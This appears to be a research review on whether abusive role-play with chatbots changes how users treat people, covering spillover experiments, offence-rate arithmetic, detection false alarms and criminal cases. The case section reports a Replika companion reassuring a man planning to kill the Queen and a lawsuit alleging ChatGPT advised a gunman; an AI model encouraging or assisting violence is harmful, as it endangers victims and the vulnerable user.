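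Role-play with a chatbot resembles some kinds of abuse more than others. Typing a threat to a character is almost the same act as typing one to a former partner, whereas pressing a button on a game controller is nothing like stabbing someone. If behavior in role-play carries over to real relationships, it should therefore appear in insults, threats and demands sent by phone before it appears in physical violence. Abusive messages would also be easier to study because they leave a record.

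### Feature by feature

The directions below are for role-play compared with an older medium with similar content. "Stronger" means a larger effect on the user, which could be harmful or protective depending on the part.

| Feature | Expected direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| User writes the act | Stronger, especially for attitudes and if the user has to justify the abuse | Moderate for attitudes, from classic experiments on other subjects; weak for aggression |
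| User plays the victim | May increase empathy, or tolerance of abuse if the story rewards it | Weak for empathy, from small virtual-reality studies; none for tolerance |
| Victim responds | Either way, depending on the response and what the user wants | Very weak; sycophancy research covers advice, not characters |
| Content adapts to the user | Stronger if it prolongs use; otherwise perhaps little change | Weak; tailored political messages gained little |
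| Memory across sessions | Stronger practice of control, but possibly more guilt | Very weak; users' posts only |
| No end point | Higher dose, with an unknown effect | Argument only |
| Nobody else present | Less disapproval, but also less encouragement | Very weak; one small game experiment |
| Text instead of images | Weaker for physical violence, perhaps stronger for threats and insults | Weak for the first, argument only for the second |

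## Does mistreating a machine change how people treat each other?

Several experiments have found small changes in how people treat strangers just after dealing with a machine, an effect known as spillover. These experiments are the closest direct evidence on whether abusive role-play could affect how users treat other people. But most of them compared a machine with a human partner, not a mistreated machine with a well-treated one. They are therefore better evidence about the effects of using AI than of abusing it, and none shows that simulated abuse leads to abuse of real people.

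### Harsher ratings after working with "AI"

*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,261 people in total. Participants spent two and a half minutes working with a partner on a funny caption for a photo. Some believed the partner was an AI and others believed it was a person called Alex, but GPT-4 wrote all the partner's replies. Participants then rated a caption that another participant, Taylor, had supposedly written.

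People who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor slightly lower marks (d = 0.24). In the second experiment, the difference was d = 0.24 when Taylor would see the rating and d = 0.21 when only the researchers would. Separate judges found the two groups' captions equally funny, so the "AI" group did not give lower marks because they had got used to better jokes.

Participants were also more demanding towards the supposed AI and treated it more as a tool. Tey and colleagues think this attitude carried over to Taylor. That is plausible, but they did not vary how demanding people were, so the experiments can't show that the attitude caused the lower marks. And because everyone had a partner, the experiments can't show whether working with an AI made people harsher or working with Alex made them kinder.

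### Cooperation after playing against a bot

*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with a much larger sample of 4,171 people. Participants played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other (defecting). Their opponent was a simple program, though some participants believed it was a person. The program always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or copied the participant's previous move. Participants then played ten rounds with a real person they had not met before.

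People who had knowingly played a bot cooperated less with the new person. The odds ratio was 0.48 in the first experiment and 0.74 in the second. If 60 per cent of people would cooperate after playing a supposed human, these ratios imply that about 42 and 53 per cent would cooperate after knowingly playing a bot.

The second estimate is more trustworthy. In the first experiment, Harrell and Traeger paired people who had faced the same kind of opponent, so two players who had both just played a defecting bot could make each other less cooperative. Those who had played a bot were also more likely to suspect that their new partner wasn't human. In the second experiment, random pairing removed most of this difference in suspicion, but the effect on cooperation remained.

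People who had played a program that always defected cooperated less with the new person as the rounds went on, compared with people whose program had chosen at random. Those who had played a cooperative program cooperated more, though in the second experiment this effect faded by about the fifth round. The effects were about as large when people knew they had played a bot as when they thought they had played a human.

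A participant playing against a defecting bot is being treated badly, which is closer to playing the victim in a role-play than the abuser. The closest participants came to mistreating the machine was exploiting a program that always cooperated, which they did more readily when they knew it was a bot. Participants who had faced constant cooperation were then more cooperative with the new person than those who had faced random choices. This is only weak evidence against the worry that people who exploit compliant chatbots will go on to exploit people, because the analysis held constant how each participant had behaved in the first game. It therefore doesn't measure how exploiting the bot affected the participants who did it most.

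*Collaborating with LLM-based Chatbots Can Reduce Prosociality* (Pisch, Undorf and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller laboratory experiment in which 158 people solved a difficult language task with either a person or an AI assistant. The researchers then measured participants' attitudes with a reaction-time test and their generosity with a game in which one player decides how to share money. Working with the AI reduced prosociality, but only among women. A subgroup result from 158 people needs replication, and Harrell and Traeger, whose sample was about 26 times as large, found no sign that gender changed the effect of playing a bot.

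### Unfair machines and selfish people

Being treated unfairly by an AI may also affect how people respond to wrongdoing by others. In *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024), an AI or a person gave each participant an unfair share of money or tasks. Participants then decided whether to punish a different player who had been selfish, at some cost to themselves.

| Experiment | Participants | Punished after an unfair AI | Punished after an unfair person |
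|---|---|---|---|
| 1: both games about money | 499 | 12% | 19% |
| 2a: a year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 78% | 88% |
| 2b: a year after ChatGPT's release | 521 | 74% | 84% |
| 3: first game about time, with real payoffs in the second | 1,004 | 64% | 77% |

Punishment was probably more common in the later experiments because it also rewarded a player who had behaved fairly. The gap appeared in all four experiments, including the one where the two games were about different things. Participants blamed the AI less than they blamed a person for the same unfair treatment, and Zhang, Kyung and colleagues argue that this lower blame weakened participants' wish to punish injustice afterwards.

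They conclude that unfair AI "may desensitize people to the bad behavior of others", which would matter for the desensitisation hypothesis. But they compared people treated unfairly by an AI with people who had just been treated unfairly by another person, and the second group may have been unusually keen to punish someone. Harrell and Traeger point out that there was no neutral or generous AI for comparison. Without one, the results can't show whether unfair treatment by the AI made people indifferent or unfair treatment by a person made them keener to punish.

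### Can a kind machine make people seem less human?

In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) propose and test the idea that people who see an emotional, humanlike mind in a machine come to think of machines and humans as more alike. Because people still rate the machine's mind below a human's, this lowers their view of humans.

In one experiment, 195 people watched the same robot either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance attributed more of a mind to it and were more supportive of harsh working conditions, such as replacing factory workers' meals with shakes or housing them in capsule rooms (3.04 versus 2.64 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.38).

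In another experiment, 651 people read about one of three AI services. Those who read about a virtual therapist that responded to emotions saw people in general as slightly less human than those who read about a program that analysed surveys (d = 0.21). Reading about a clever diagnostic program had no such effect, so emotional ability seems to matter more than intelligence.

The effect also depended on how closely the machine resembled a person. In an experiment with 451 people, the dancing robot lowered their view of humanity when its abilities were similar to a person's (d = 0.32). When the description added X-ray and thermal vision, the effect reversed (d = -0.37). This supports the proposed explanation, because a robot that is clearly unlike a person should not lower people's view of humans.

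*How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, a summary from Kim's university, LSE, also reports that after learning about emotionally intelligent AI, people were more willing to choose a company with a reputation for treating its workers badly. But the headline is too strong, because participants gave opinions or made choices as consumers, and nobody observed how they treated an employee. They also watched or read about the machines rather than talking to them.

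If Kim and McGill are right, an affectionate companion could lower a user's view of people at least as much as an abused one. A study that compared abusive role-play with no chatbot might therefore find a change that the abuse didn't cause. Gentle role-play with the same chatbot would be a better comparison.

### When people are hostile to the machine

*Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, a critical review of claims about AI assistants, describes the effect of people's behaviour towards these assistants on their real-life interactions as unclear. The nearest thing to an experiment in which people mistreat a chatbot and researchers then observe them with a human is by Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*

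The researchers recruited 200 Americans who supervised other people at work. Participants asked ChatGPT to help with a public statement about a company's faulty toy, then with an ethical dilemma about the same company. The researchers told some participants to blame ChatGPT and say it should be ashamed of its answers. They told others to praise it, express anger or stay neutral. Everyone then had five minutes to answer an email from Jamie, a fictional subordinate who had forgotten an important product test.

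Two raters who did not know the conditions scored the emails, 151 of which were usable. On a five-point scale, hostility averaged 2.08 among people who had blamed ChatGPT and 1.21 among people who had praised it. The difference is a d of roughly 0.8, far larger than the other effects in this area.

The gap between the two groups is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Bernays and colleagues do not report how either group's emails compared with the neutral group's, so the gap may exist because praising ChatGPT made people kinder. They also mention no difference for participants who expressed anger, which is at least as close to abuse as blame is. The two situations were also very similar. Participants spent two tasks telling an underperforming assistant that it should be ashamed, then had to answer an underperforming subordinate, and some may have assumed that the researchers wanted the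 same tone. Jamie was fictional, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have sent such an email to a real colleague.

Even so, the design is useful because it varied how people treated the machine, which most of the other experiments did not. To study abusive role-play, researchers could have participants play an abuser, play a kind character or write an unrelated story, then observe how they treat a real person in a different situation.

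Data from ordinary use can show how often people are hostile to chatbots, but not how that hostility affects the users. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) examined 777,453 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people try out AI models. At most 4.96 per cent of users' messages contained mistreatment, or 0.90 per cent after adjusting for false alarms. Both figures include attempts to manipulate the model and requests for harmful text, as well as insults and threats.

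The audit also separated hostility in a user's opening message from hostility that came after a reply. Selection accounted for most of the variation, which suggests that many hostile users were already hostile when they arrived and were not reacting to the model. Selection also makes surveys of people with AI partners hard to interpret, because any users who are more sexist or sexually aggressive than other people may have been so before they downloaded the app.

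In an experiment in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), people judged how someone behaved towards a robot or tablet. They rated aggressive behaviour about 1.7 standard deviations higher for mistreatment than neutral behaviour. This bears on the claim that simulated abuse makes abuse seem normal, because it suggests that people can still recognise aggression towards a device as mistreatment, at least when they are watching someone else. It doesn't show whether they would still do so after months of acting out the aggression themselves.

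### The norm-leakage hypothesis

Gu and colleagues explain spillover with a hypothesis they call norm leakage. People learn to be polite and to give as well as take because others object if they don't. A chatbot answers just as quickly when the user is curt. Users therefore get used to giving orders, especially if the chatbot flatters them, and this habit may somewhat affect how they talk to and judge other people.

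The idea that people's habits with machines affect how they treat each other reverses an older idea in computer research, that people bring their social habits to machines. Both could be true. Someone might start by saying "please" to a chatbot out of habit, stop after a month because it makes no difference, and then say it less at home.

The experiments fit the hypothesis only partly. In the caption experiments, participants were more demanding towards the supposed AI but not measurably less polite. The effect on their later ratings was also no stronger among people with more chatbot experience. A habit that builds up with practice might produce a stronger effect in those people, although one short session is a poor test of this.

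Gu and colleagues write that the "durability and real-world magnitude of these effects remain unclear", and that most of the findings are short-term. They cite a four-week study in which people who used AI more also socialised less, but acknowledge that it can't establish a cause because it had no group without AI. Messaging apps had made people brief and direct before chatbots spread. Some users may practise patience with a chatbot.

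Their most important concession for abusive role-play is that people who are curt with a machine may not carry the habit over to other people, "particularly in intimate or high-stakes relationships". A man who snaps at a chatbot all day may still speak gently to his partner because he knows her well and has a lot to lose. If habits carry over least in close relationships, ratings of a stranger's caption are a poor guide to partner abuse.

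The hypothesis is also about a lack of courtesy, not cruelty. People may become curt without noticing, since it saves effort and few would call it wrong, but most people's moral standards discourage them from threatening a partner.

### Does it matter if the chatbot seems conscious?

Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, argue that spillover depends on whether the user sees a mind in the machine. They take no position on whether AI is conscious. In their account, if a chatbot seems to have experiences as a person does, the user applies the same schema, or mental model, to both, so behaviour towards the chatbot should carry over to people more easily. A user who sees only a text generator would apply a different schema, and less should carry over.

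They suggest that being cruel to such a machine could act as relief, making the user less cruel to people, or as practice, making the user more cruel. They think practice is more likely. By the same reasoning, kindness to a chatbot should make people kinder.

As part of their case, they describe a study by Garg and Sengupta that followed 18 families with voice assistants for an average of 58 weeks. It found that children often carried the aggressive tone they used with the assistant into conversations with friends and family. One parent said that a son would start shouting when he felt ignored, as he did at the device. The study is unusually close to everyday life, but it had no comparison group of families without an assistant, and young children shout at their parents in those homes too.

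Their remaining argument against the idea that bullying a chatbot relieves anger draws on catharsis research, but they go too far when they write that it "would only result in increased aggression" towards people. The large meta-analysis of anger management described earlier found that aggressive activities neither raised nor lowered anger much on average. This is a good reason to doubt that bullying a chatbot brings relief, but it doesn't establish that such bullying is practice for mistreating people.

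The evidence on perceived minds is mixed too. Guingrich and Graziano cite an experiment by Velez and colleagues in which 184 people played a video game with a helpful partner. Those who believed the partner was human were then more generous to a stranger than those who believed it was a computer. This fits Guingrich and Graziano's argument that seeing a mind in a partner strengthens carry-over. But in much larger experiments by Harrell and Traeger, a partner's cooperation or betrayal carried over about equally whether people thought the partner was a bot or a human. If the argument were right, the supposed human should have had the larger effect. A possible reply is that these experiments tested whether people pick up a partner's behaviour, whereas the argument about abuse concerns people's own behaviour.

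A direct test would need four groups. Half the participants would play an abusive character and half a neutral one. Within each half, some would use a chatbot designed to seem conscious and others the same chatbot designed to seem mechanical. The researchers would then observe how each participant treated a real person. The theory predicts that the abusive scene would increase aggression more among people who used the conscious-seeming version. If it raised aggression by d = 0.24 with that version and not at all with the other, the experiment would need about 545 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between versions.

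Changing how conscious the chatbot seems could be the hardest part. Guingrich and Graziano describe a study by Stein and colleagues in which people saw more of a mind in a humanoid robot than in a text chatbot, whatever the researchers said about the software. A voice or a face might therefore work better than a written claim that the chatbot has feelings, but it would also make the scene more vivid. Asking participants whether the chatbot has a mind may not be enough to check that the change worked, because Banks (2019) found that people's direct answers did not match the minds they implicitly attributed to a machine when explaining its behaviour.

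It would also help to add a group that treats the conscious-seeming chatbot kindly. Guingrich and Graziano would expect people in this group to become kinder to others, while Kim and McGill would expect them to see others as less human. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), a later three-week trial, found that people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships, but its main measure of impact counted both helpful and harmful changes.

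### How far is this from abuse?

The experiments differ from abusive role-play in what people did with the machine, how long they did it and what the researchers measured afterwards.

| Experiment | Contact with the machine | Length | Outcome with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tey and colleagues | Wrote captions with it | 2.5 minutes | Marks for a stranger's caption |
| Harrell and Traeger | Played a cooperation game | Ten rounds | Cooperation with a stranger |
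| Pisch and colleagues | Solved a language task with it | One session | Attitudes and sharing money |
| Zhang, Kyung and colleagues | Received an unfair share from it | One decision | Punishing a selfish player |
| Kim and McGill | Watched or read about it | A short clip or text | Views of people and working conditions |
| Bernays and colleagues | Blamed, praised or was angry at it | Two tasks | Email to a fictional subordinate |

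Hardly any of these outcomes is aggression by the definition used in research on games and pornography, though the hostile emails come closest. A low mark for a caption might hurt Taylor's feelings, but the people who gave it probably didn't intend to. Refusing to punish a selfish player harms nobody directly.

The researchers also measured outcomes almost immediately, and no participants returned a week later. Tey and colleagues suggest that a "cool down" period between using AI and judging a person might help, which would work only if the effect is brief. A small effect could matter if it lasted, but a mood that passes in ten minutes could hardly explain a pattern of control over a partner.

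Unlike users in a role-play, the participants who worked with a supposed AI were not pretending to be anyone. A user who plays an abuser knows that the character's conduct is invented, which may keep it separate from real life. But abusive role-play is far more extreme than a demanding request for a caption, and some users repeat it for months. The fiction could make the effect of role-play smaller than in the experiments, while the severity and repetition could make it larger, so the experiments can't provide even a minimum or maximum estimate for role-play.

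Some researchers have nevertheless written as if the link were established. Chu and colleagues state that abusive exchanges with companions, left unchecked, "can normalize abusive patterns of behavior in broader social contexts". But their Reddit screenshots don't measure how the users treated anyone afterwards. The spillover experiments make the claim somewhat more plausible, because they show that a few minutes with a machine can change how people treat a stranger. They don't show that crueler exchanges produce larger changes, and a forecast about abusive role-play would need that evidence.

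## What can the evidence forecast about a user or a population?

The evidence supports rough forecasts about large groups of users, but not about whether a particular user will hurt someone. The group forecasts rely on numbers from other research, because nobody has measured how much abusive role-play changes aggression. If its effect matched the link found for violent games, and several generous assumptions held, role-play would raise the share of people who commit a given offence in a year from 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. Other plausible assumptions lead to no change, or to a much larger rise among people already at high risk.

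### From a correlation to an offence rate

The example uses the r = 0.08 that Prescott and colleagues found for violent games and later physical aggression after their fuller controls. Suppose that abusive role-play has the same link with aggression and that the link is causal. Suppose also that 1 per cent of non-users commit a given offence each year, a round number and not an estimate for any real crime. The example also assumes that aggression follows a bell curve and that the offenders are the people at the top of it, so the researchers' scale and the offence reflect a single underlying tendency.

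1. Convert r to d. For two groups of equal size, d = 2r/√(1 − r²), which is 0.16/0.997, or about 0.16. The average user is 0.16 standard deviations more aggressive than the average non-user.
2. Find the cut-off for offending. The top 1 per cent of a bell curve starts 2.33 standard deviations above the average.
3. Move the curve. The users' average is 0.16 higher, so the same cut-off is only 2.17 standard deviations above it.
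4. Read off the new rate. About 1.5 per cent of a bell curve lies more than 2.17 standard deviations above its average.

The users' rate is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d), where p is the non-users' rate, Φ is the same bell-curve function as in the game meta-analyses and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Role-play would therefore add about 5 offenders per 1,000 users to the 10 who would have offended anyway, a 50 per cent increase. The increase is this large because a small shift in a bell curve makes a large proportional difference at its far end.

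Furukawa and Leucht (2011), in *How to Obtain NNT from Cohen's d*, tested this kind of conversion on ten drug trials with 4,278 schizophrenia patients. In 35 of 36 comparisons, the prediction fell within the margin of error of the actual result. But the test provides little evidence about rare outcomes. About 1 per cent of patients on a placebo reached one such outcome, and the formula predicted one extra success for every 74 patients treated. In the trials, treated patients did slightly worse than those on a placebo, but there were too few successes to draw a conclusion.

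### Changing the assumptions

The most important question is how much of the link is causal. If the link is entirely a selection effect, the 1.5 per cent of users who offend would do so without the chatbot too. If selection explains half of the gap, about 1.2 per cent would offend without role-play, and role-play accounts for the remaining 0.3 points.

The aggression scale may also predict the offence poorly. If a rise of one standard deviation on the scale raised the tendency to commit the offence by only 0.3 standard deviations, the rate among users would be 1.1 per cent. If the two were unrelated, it would stay at 1 per cent. The scale could instead understate the effect on the offence, because scenes about controlling a partner might affect partner abuse more than they affect general aggression.

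Assuming a bell curve is riskier than it looks, because all the offenders are at one end of it. Role-play might make mild people a little more irritable and leave the most aggressive people as they were, which would raise the average without adding any offenders. The spread of scores matters too. A standard deviation 7 per cent smaller among users would cancel the whole increase in offenders. If role-play instead made some people calmer and others more aggressive, leaving the average unchanged but increasing the standard deviation by 10 per cent, the share of offenders would rise to 1.7 per cent.

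Even the first step relies on an unstated assumption that there are as many users as non-users. If only one person in 20 engaged in abusive role-play, a correlation of 0.08 between use and aggression would correspond to a d of about 0.37.

| Assumption changed | Rate without role-play | Rate with role-play | Extra offenders per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.5% | 5 |
| The link is all selection | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0 |
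| Half of the link is selection | 1.2% | 1.5% | 3 |
| The scale is only weakly related to the offence (0.3) | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1 |
| Scores are 7 per cent less spread out among users | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0 |
| The average is unchanged, but scores are 10 per cent more spread out | 1.0% | 1.7% | 7 |
| One person in 20 is a user | 1.0% | 2.5% | 15 |
| Role-play is protective (d = -0.16) | 1.0% | 0.6% | -4 |
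| High-risk group, same effect | 10% | 13% | 31 |
| High-risk group, larger effect (d = 0.4) | 10% | 19% | 89 |

The last two rows concern people who are already likely to offend, perhaps because they have done so before. The same d of 0.16 adds six times as many offenders per 1,000 in this group as in the general population. A forecast for this group could instead assume the same relative increase as in the general population. *Number needed to treat (NNT) in clinical literature*, a review of how medical researchers report such figures, notes that relative effects tend to vary less between risk groups than absolute ones. A 50 per cent increase would take the rate from 10 to 15 per cent, rather than the 13 per cent that a constant d gives.

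An effect confined to high-risk users could barely change the average. Suppose that 5 per cent of users are high-risk and commit half of the offences, and that role-play affects only them, with d = 0.4. The offence rate for all users would rise from 1 per cent to about 1.4 per cent, nearly as much as in the original example. But the average effect across all users would be a d of only 0.02, or an r of 0.01, which could easily go undetected even in a meta-analysis as large as the one by Drummond and colleagues.

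### Many users and one user

If a million people engaged in abusive role-play, the original assumptions would imply about 5,000 extra offenders a year, though, as with games, only if the link is causal. An effect too small to notice in one person can matter across millions. For example, Furukawa and Leucht calculate that a new antidepressant with an advantage of only d = 0.2 could help at least 100,000 more people recover among the two million treated in Japan each year.

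The same figures are almost useless for judging an individual. About 985 of every 1,000 users would not commit the offence that year, compared with 990 of every 1,000 non-users, so anyone who treated abusive role-play as a sign of a future offender would nearly always be wrong. Even if d were 0.8, five times as large, about 94 per cent of users would still not offend.

It would also be hard to blame role-play for a particular offence. In the example, 10 of the 15 offenders per 1,000 users would have offended anyway. If we knew only that an offender had used a chatbot this way, and assumed that role-play never prevents an offence, there would be about a one-in-three chance that they would not have offended without it. Even this estimate relies on assumptions that favour a harmful effect.

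### How often would a detector be wrong?

A company could look at what users write, as well as whether they engage in abusive role-play. Imagine a detector that flags 80 per cent of future offenders and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else. Both figures are invented. Among a million users, 15,000 of whom will offend, it would flag 12,000 offenders and 98,500 other people. The share of flagged users who go on to offend is

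(0.8 × 0.015) / (0.8 × 0.015 + 0.1 × 0.985) = 0.11

so about eight out of nine alarms would be false. The detector would also miss 3,000 offenders. If a human reviewer were just as accurate and made independent mistakes, about half of the people flagged by both would go on to offend, but the number of missed offenders would rise to 5,400. Independence is optimistic, because the reviewer would be reading the same conversation.

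The ratio of false alarms to real offenders is far worse for rarer crimes. Suppose that one user in a million will commit a mass shooting this year, and that a much better detector wrongly flags only one innocent person in 1,000. Among a million users, it would flag about 1,000 innocent people and might still miss the one attacker.

Real detectors may do better or worse than these. In Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera article, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez said that current models cannot "reliably" tell a hypothetical conversation, such as a novelist working out a murder plot, from one likely to lead to harm. The article also describes a man whom Anthropic reported to the San Francisco police over alleged threats to its chief executive. He said he had been joking, and the police did not detain or charge him. The report might have been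 a false alarm, but even if he never carries out a threat, that would not prove he was joking.

AI companies already refer some users to law enforcement. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for its figure. Without a record of what happened afterwards, the number of referrals can't show how accurate they were. Pressure for more referrals is growing. In December 2026, 21 American prosecutors asked AI companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to police or mental health crisis teams, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They also want a crisis mode that users cannot switch off by describing the conversation as role-play. This would close a loophole, but it would also apply to some people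 who really are writing fiction.

### What criminal cases can show

The most detailed public record of a chatbot's part in an attack comes from the case of Jaswant Singh Chail. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Chail, then 19, in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He said he was there to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika companion called Sarai, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*.

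In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), the judge said that Chail conceived the plan in early 2021, bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. The chatbot therefore can't have given him the idea.

The chatbot, Sarai, may have strengthened Chail's resolve. On 22 December, he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him. The psychiatrists disagreed about whether he was psychotic, but one on each side thought the chatbot might have encouraged him. One said that his loneliness, depression and suicidal state made him especially vulnerable to it. The other thought that its supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions. Chail said the hope of being with Sarai after death was quite a big motive.

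The chatbot may also have helped to stop him. It had once replied that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered this while hiding in the grounds, and gave himself up. Hilliard accepted this account. The message is in the chat log, but only Chail could say what effect it had, and he was not always consistent about his experiences.

The case is some evidence for both encouragement and restraint, in the same man within the same month. It also only loosely resembles abusive role-play. Chail thought of himself as a Sith, a kind of villain from *Star Wars*, but he was telling the chatbot about a real plan, not acting out an attack on a character.

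In a more recent case, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy confirmed in a letter to the Canadian government that an automated system had detected the shooter's ChatGPT account and that human reviewers had examined it (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the attack, the company found that the shooter had used a second account.

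It is unclear from the letter whether the conversations were fiction, planning or both. One lawsuit alleges that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Courthouse News reports that other plaintiffs claim the shooter kept "planning scenarios involving gun violence" on the second account. A "scenario" could be a story or a rehearsal for the attack, and outsiders can't check which. British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

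Even the full history would not isolate the chatbot's effect. In October 2026, US authorities charged a person from Washington state with conspiring in the attack. They allege that this person was in contact with the shooter for at least six months beforehand, sent money, gave tactical advice and offered to broadcast the killings. An FBI official said that officials didn't know if the shooter would have gone ahead without this help (Bellisle, 2026, *Washington resident conspired with Canadian school shooter before attack, officials say*). The charge is unproven, but if it is true, a human accomplice was encouraging the shooter during at least part of the time she was using ChatGPT.

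The case also shows the trade-off in the detector calculation. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would now refer the banned account to police. Looser criteria should catch more attackers but will also catch more people who would never have attacked anyone.

Other recent cases are further from role-play. A lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT advised the gunman on how to carry out the attack (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*).

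### Why counting cases does not give a rate

To find out whether role-play is linked to violence, researchers need to know how many users offended, how many did not, and the same two figures for non-users. Case reports describe a few users who offended and give no information about the other three groups. In the example above, a million users would include 10,000 offenders even if role-play had no effect, and many of them would leave disturbing chat logs for police to find. As more people use chatbots, such cases will become more common whether or not chatbots cause any of them.

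McHugh (2026), in *When The AI Says To Kill*, cites a public database that recorded 19 deaths connected to AI use between January 2025 and July 2026. Such deaths look extremely rare given that OpenAI alone has hundreds of millions of users, though the database can include only deaths that somebody has linked to a chatbot, and a link doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the death. Lawsuits are an even worse measure because one event can lead to many of them. Bond reports that the courts had received more than 30 against AI companies before September 2026, and then received 30 more in one day, all about Tumbler Ridge.

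Allen's (2025) position in *You Talkin' to Me?* is mostly sensible. Thousands of people have talked to chatbots modelled on real murderers, and Allen sees no "generalisable, straight line" from doing so to violence. Allen thinks the danger lies in rare cases of severe mental illness, where a chatbot may affirm a delusion that other people would challenge, and the Chail case is consistent with this. Allen also argues that radicalisation by chatbot, though exceedingly rare, is far more likely than someone committing violence because of a film such as *Taxi Driver*. That may be true, but a handful of cases cannot establish it without a count of unaffected users.

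Individual cases are more useful for working out how harm might happen. A dated chat log can show whether the user had a plan before using the chatbot, whether the chatbot objected, and whether a fictional character gradually became part of a real plan. Researchers could then look for the same sequence in users who did not attack anyone. If it were common among them, it would be a poor warning sign.

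### Predictions, from supported to unanswerable

In the table, "supported" predictions would hold across a wide range of plausible effects. "Weakly supported" predictions have some evidence, mostly from other media or brief experiments. "Unsupported" means the evidence is missing, contradictory or against the prediction, and "outside the data" means existing studies did not measure what the prediction is about.

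| Grade | Prediction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The great majority of users will not commit a serious violent offence in a given year | Such offences are rare, and even a large effect would leave most users as non-offenders |
| Supported | Abusive role-play alone will not identify future offenders | Nearly everyone it singled out would be a false alarm |
| Weakly supported | People who choose to play abusers will be somewhat more aggressive on average than non-users | Violent games and violent pornography show this pattern, which selection could explain |
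| Weakly supported | Any average effect on everyday aggression will be small | The better studies of games found little or none, but a chatbot may differ |
| Weakly supported | Harm, if there is any, will be concentrated in people already at risk | Some pornography studies and criminal cases fit this; the best longitudinal test did not |
| Weakly supported | Some users will react less strongly to violence after repeated scenes | Studies of games found a link with desensitisation, but nobody has tested role-play |
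| Unsupported | Abusive role-play will make a typical user violent | No study of any comparable medium shows this |
| Unsupported | Acting out abuse will drain the impulse | Physical venting does not generally reduce anger, and nobody has tested abusive scenes |
| Unsupported | Wider access will reliably raise or lower sex crime | Studies of pornography and broadband contradict each other |
| Outside the data | A named user will, or will not, attack someone | Group averages cannot settle this |
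| Outside the data | Months of playing an abuser will change how someone treats a partner | No study has followed such users and asked their partners |
| Outside the data | The spread of abusive role-play will make abuse more acceptable to people who never use it | Studies of individual users cannot detect a change in the whole society |

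## Which studies could settle the question?

No single study could settle whether abusive role-play changes how people treat each other. Randomised trials could show whether it has an effect over minutes or weeks, and studies of sudden changes in platforms' rules could show whether the effect appears across large groups of users. Most of these studies would have to be much bigger than the experiments described so far. Abuse of a partner is the most important outcome and the hardest to measure safely.

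### A laboratory trial

The quickest test would be a registered report with consenting adults. Each participant would spend half an hour in one of four ways:

- acting out an abusive scene with a chatbot
- acting out an equally exciting scene without abuse, such as a dangerous rescue
- reading an abusive scene that another participant wrote with the chatbot
- doing something unrelated to fiction or chatbots

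Researchers would also assign parts at random. In the abusive scene, some people would play the abuser and others the victim, and readers would follow the scene from one of those two points of view. In the rescue scene, people would be either the rescuer or the person in danger. People who get no scene would have no part and form a single group, making seven groups in total.

Comparing an abusive role-play scene with a rescue scene separates the effect of abuse from the effect of excitement, provided that pilot tests show similar heart rates in both. If each reader gets one role-player's transcript, readers and role-players see the same words, so a difference between the two groups would come from taking part.

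Afterwards, each participant would do a seemingly unrelated task involving a real person. They might review a stranger's work that contains a careless mistake, write feedback, and decide how many minutes of dull copying the stranger must do. The stranger would be a volunteer who had agreed to this and would actually do the copying. Raters who did not know which group each participant was in would score the feedback for insults and threats, and the researchers would withhold anything cruel from the stranger. The task would still measure only mild aggression, but it avoids the imaginary opponent and flexible scoring of the noise-blast task. A second task with a different stranger a week later would show whether any effect lasts.

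For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent limit on false positives and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of success. For d = 0.1, the answer is about 1,570 people per group, or 11,000 in all seven. If the researchers also wanted to know whether taking part matters more for abusers than for victims, and expected a difference of 0.1 between those two effects, they would need about 3,140 per group.

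The main threat to the trial is that participants would guess its purpose. People who already enjoy abusive role-play might then behave better than usual, as regular gamers did when they thought researchers expected harm. The trial would also miss anyone who refuses to take part in violent fiction, and those people might react to it more strongly.

A positive result would show that half an hour of role-play can change how adult volunteers treat a stranger soon afterwards. It would justify a longer trial but not a forecast about partner abuse. A null result would be useful only if the trial was precise enough to rule out effects large enough to matter.

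### When is a null result evidence of no effect?

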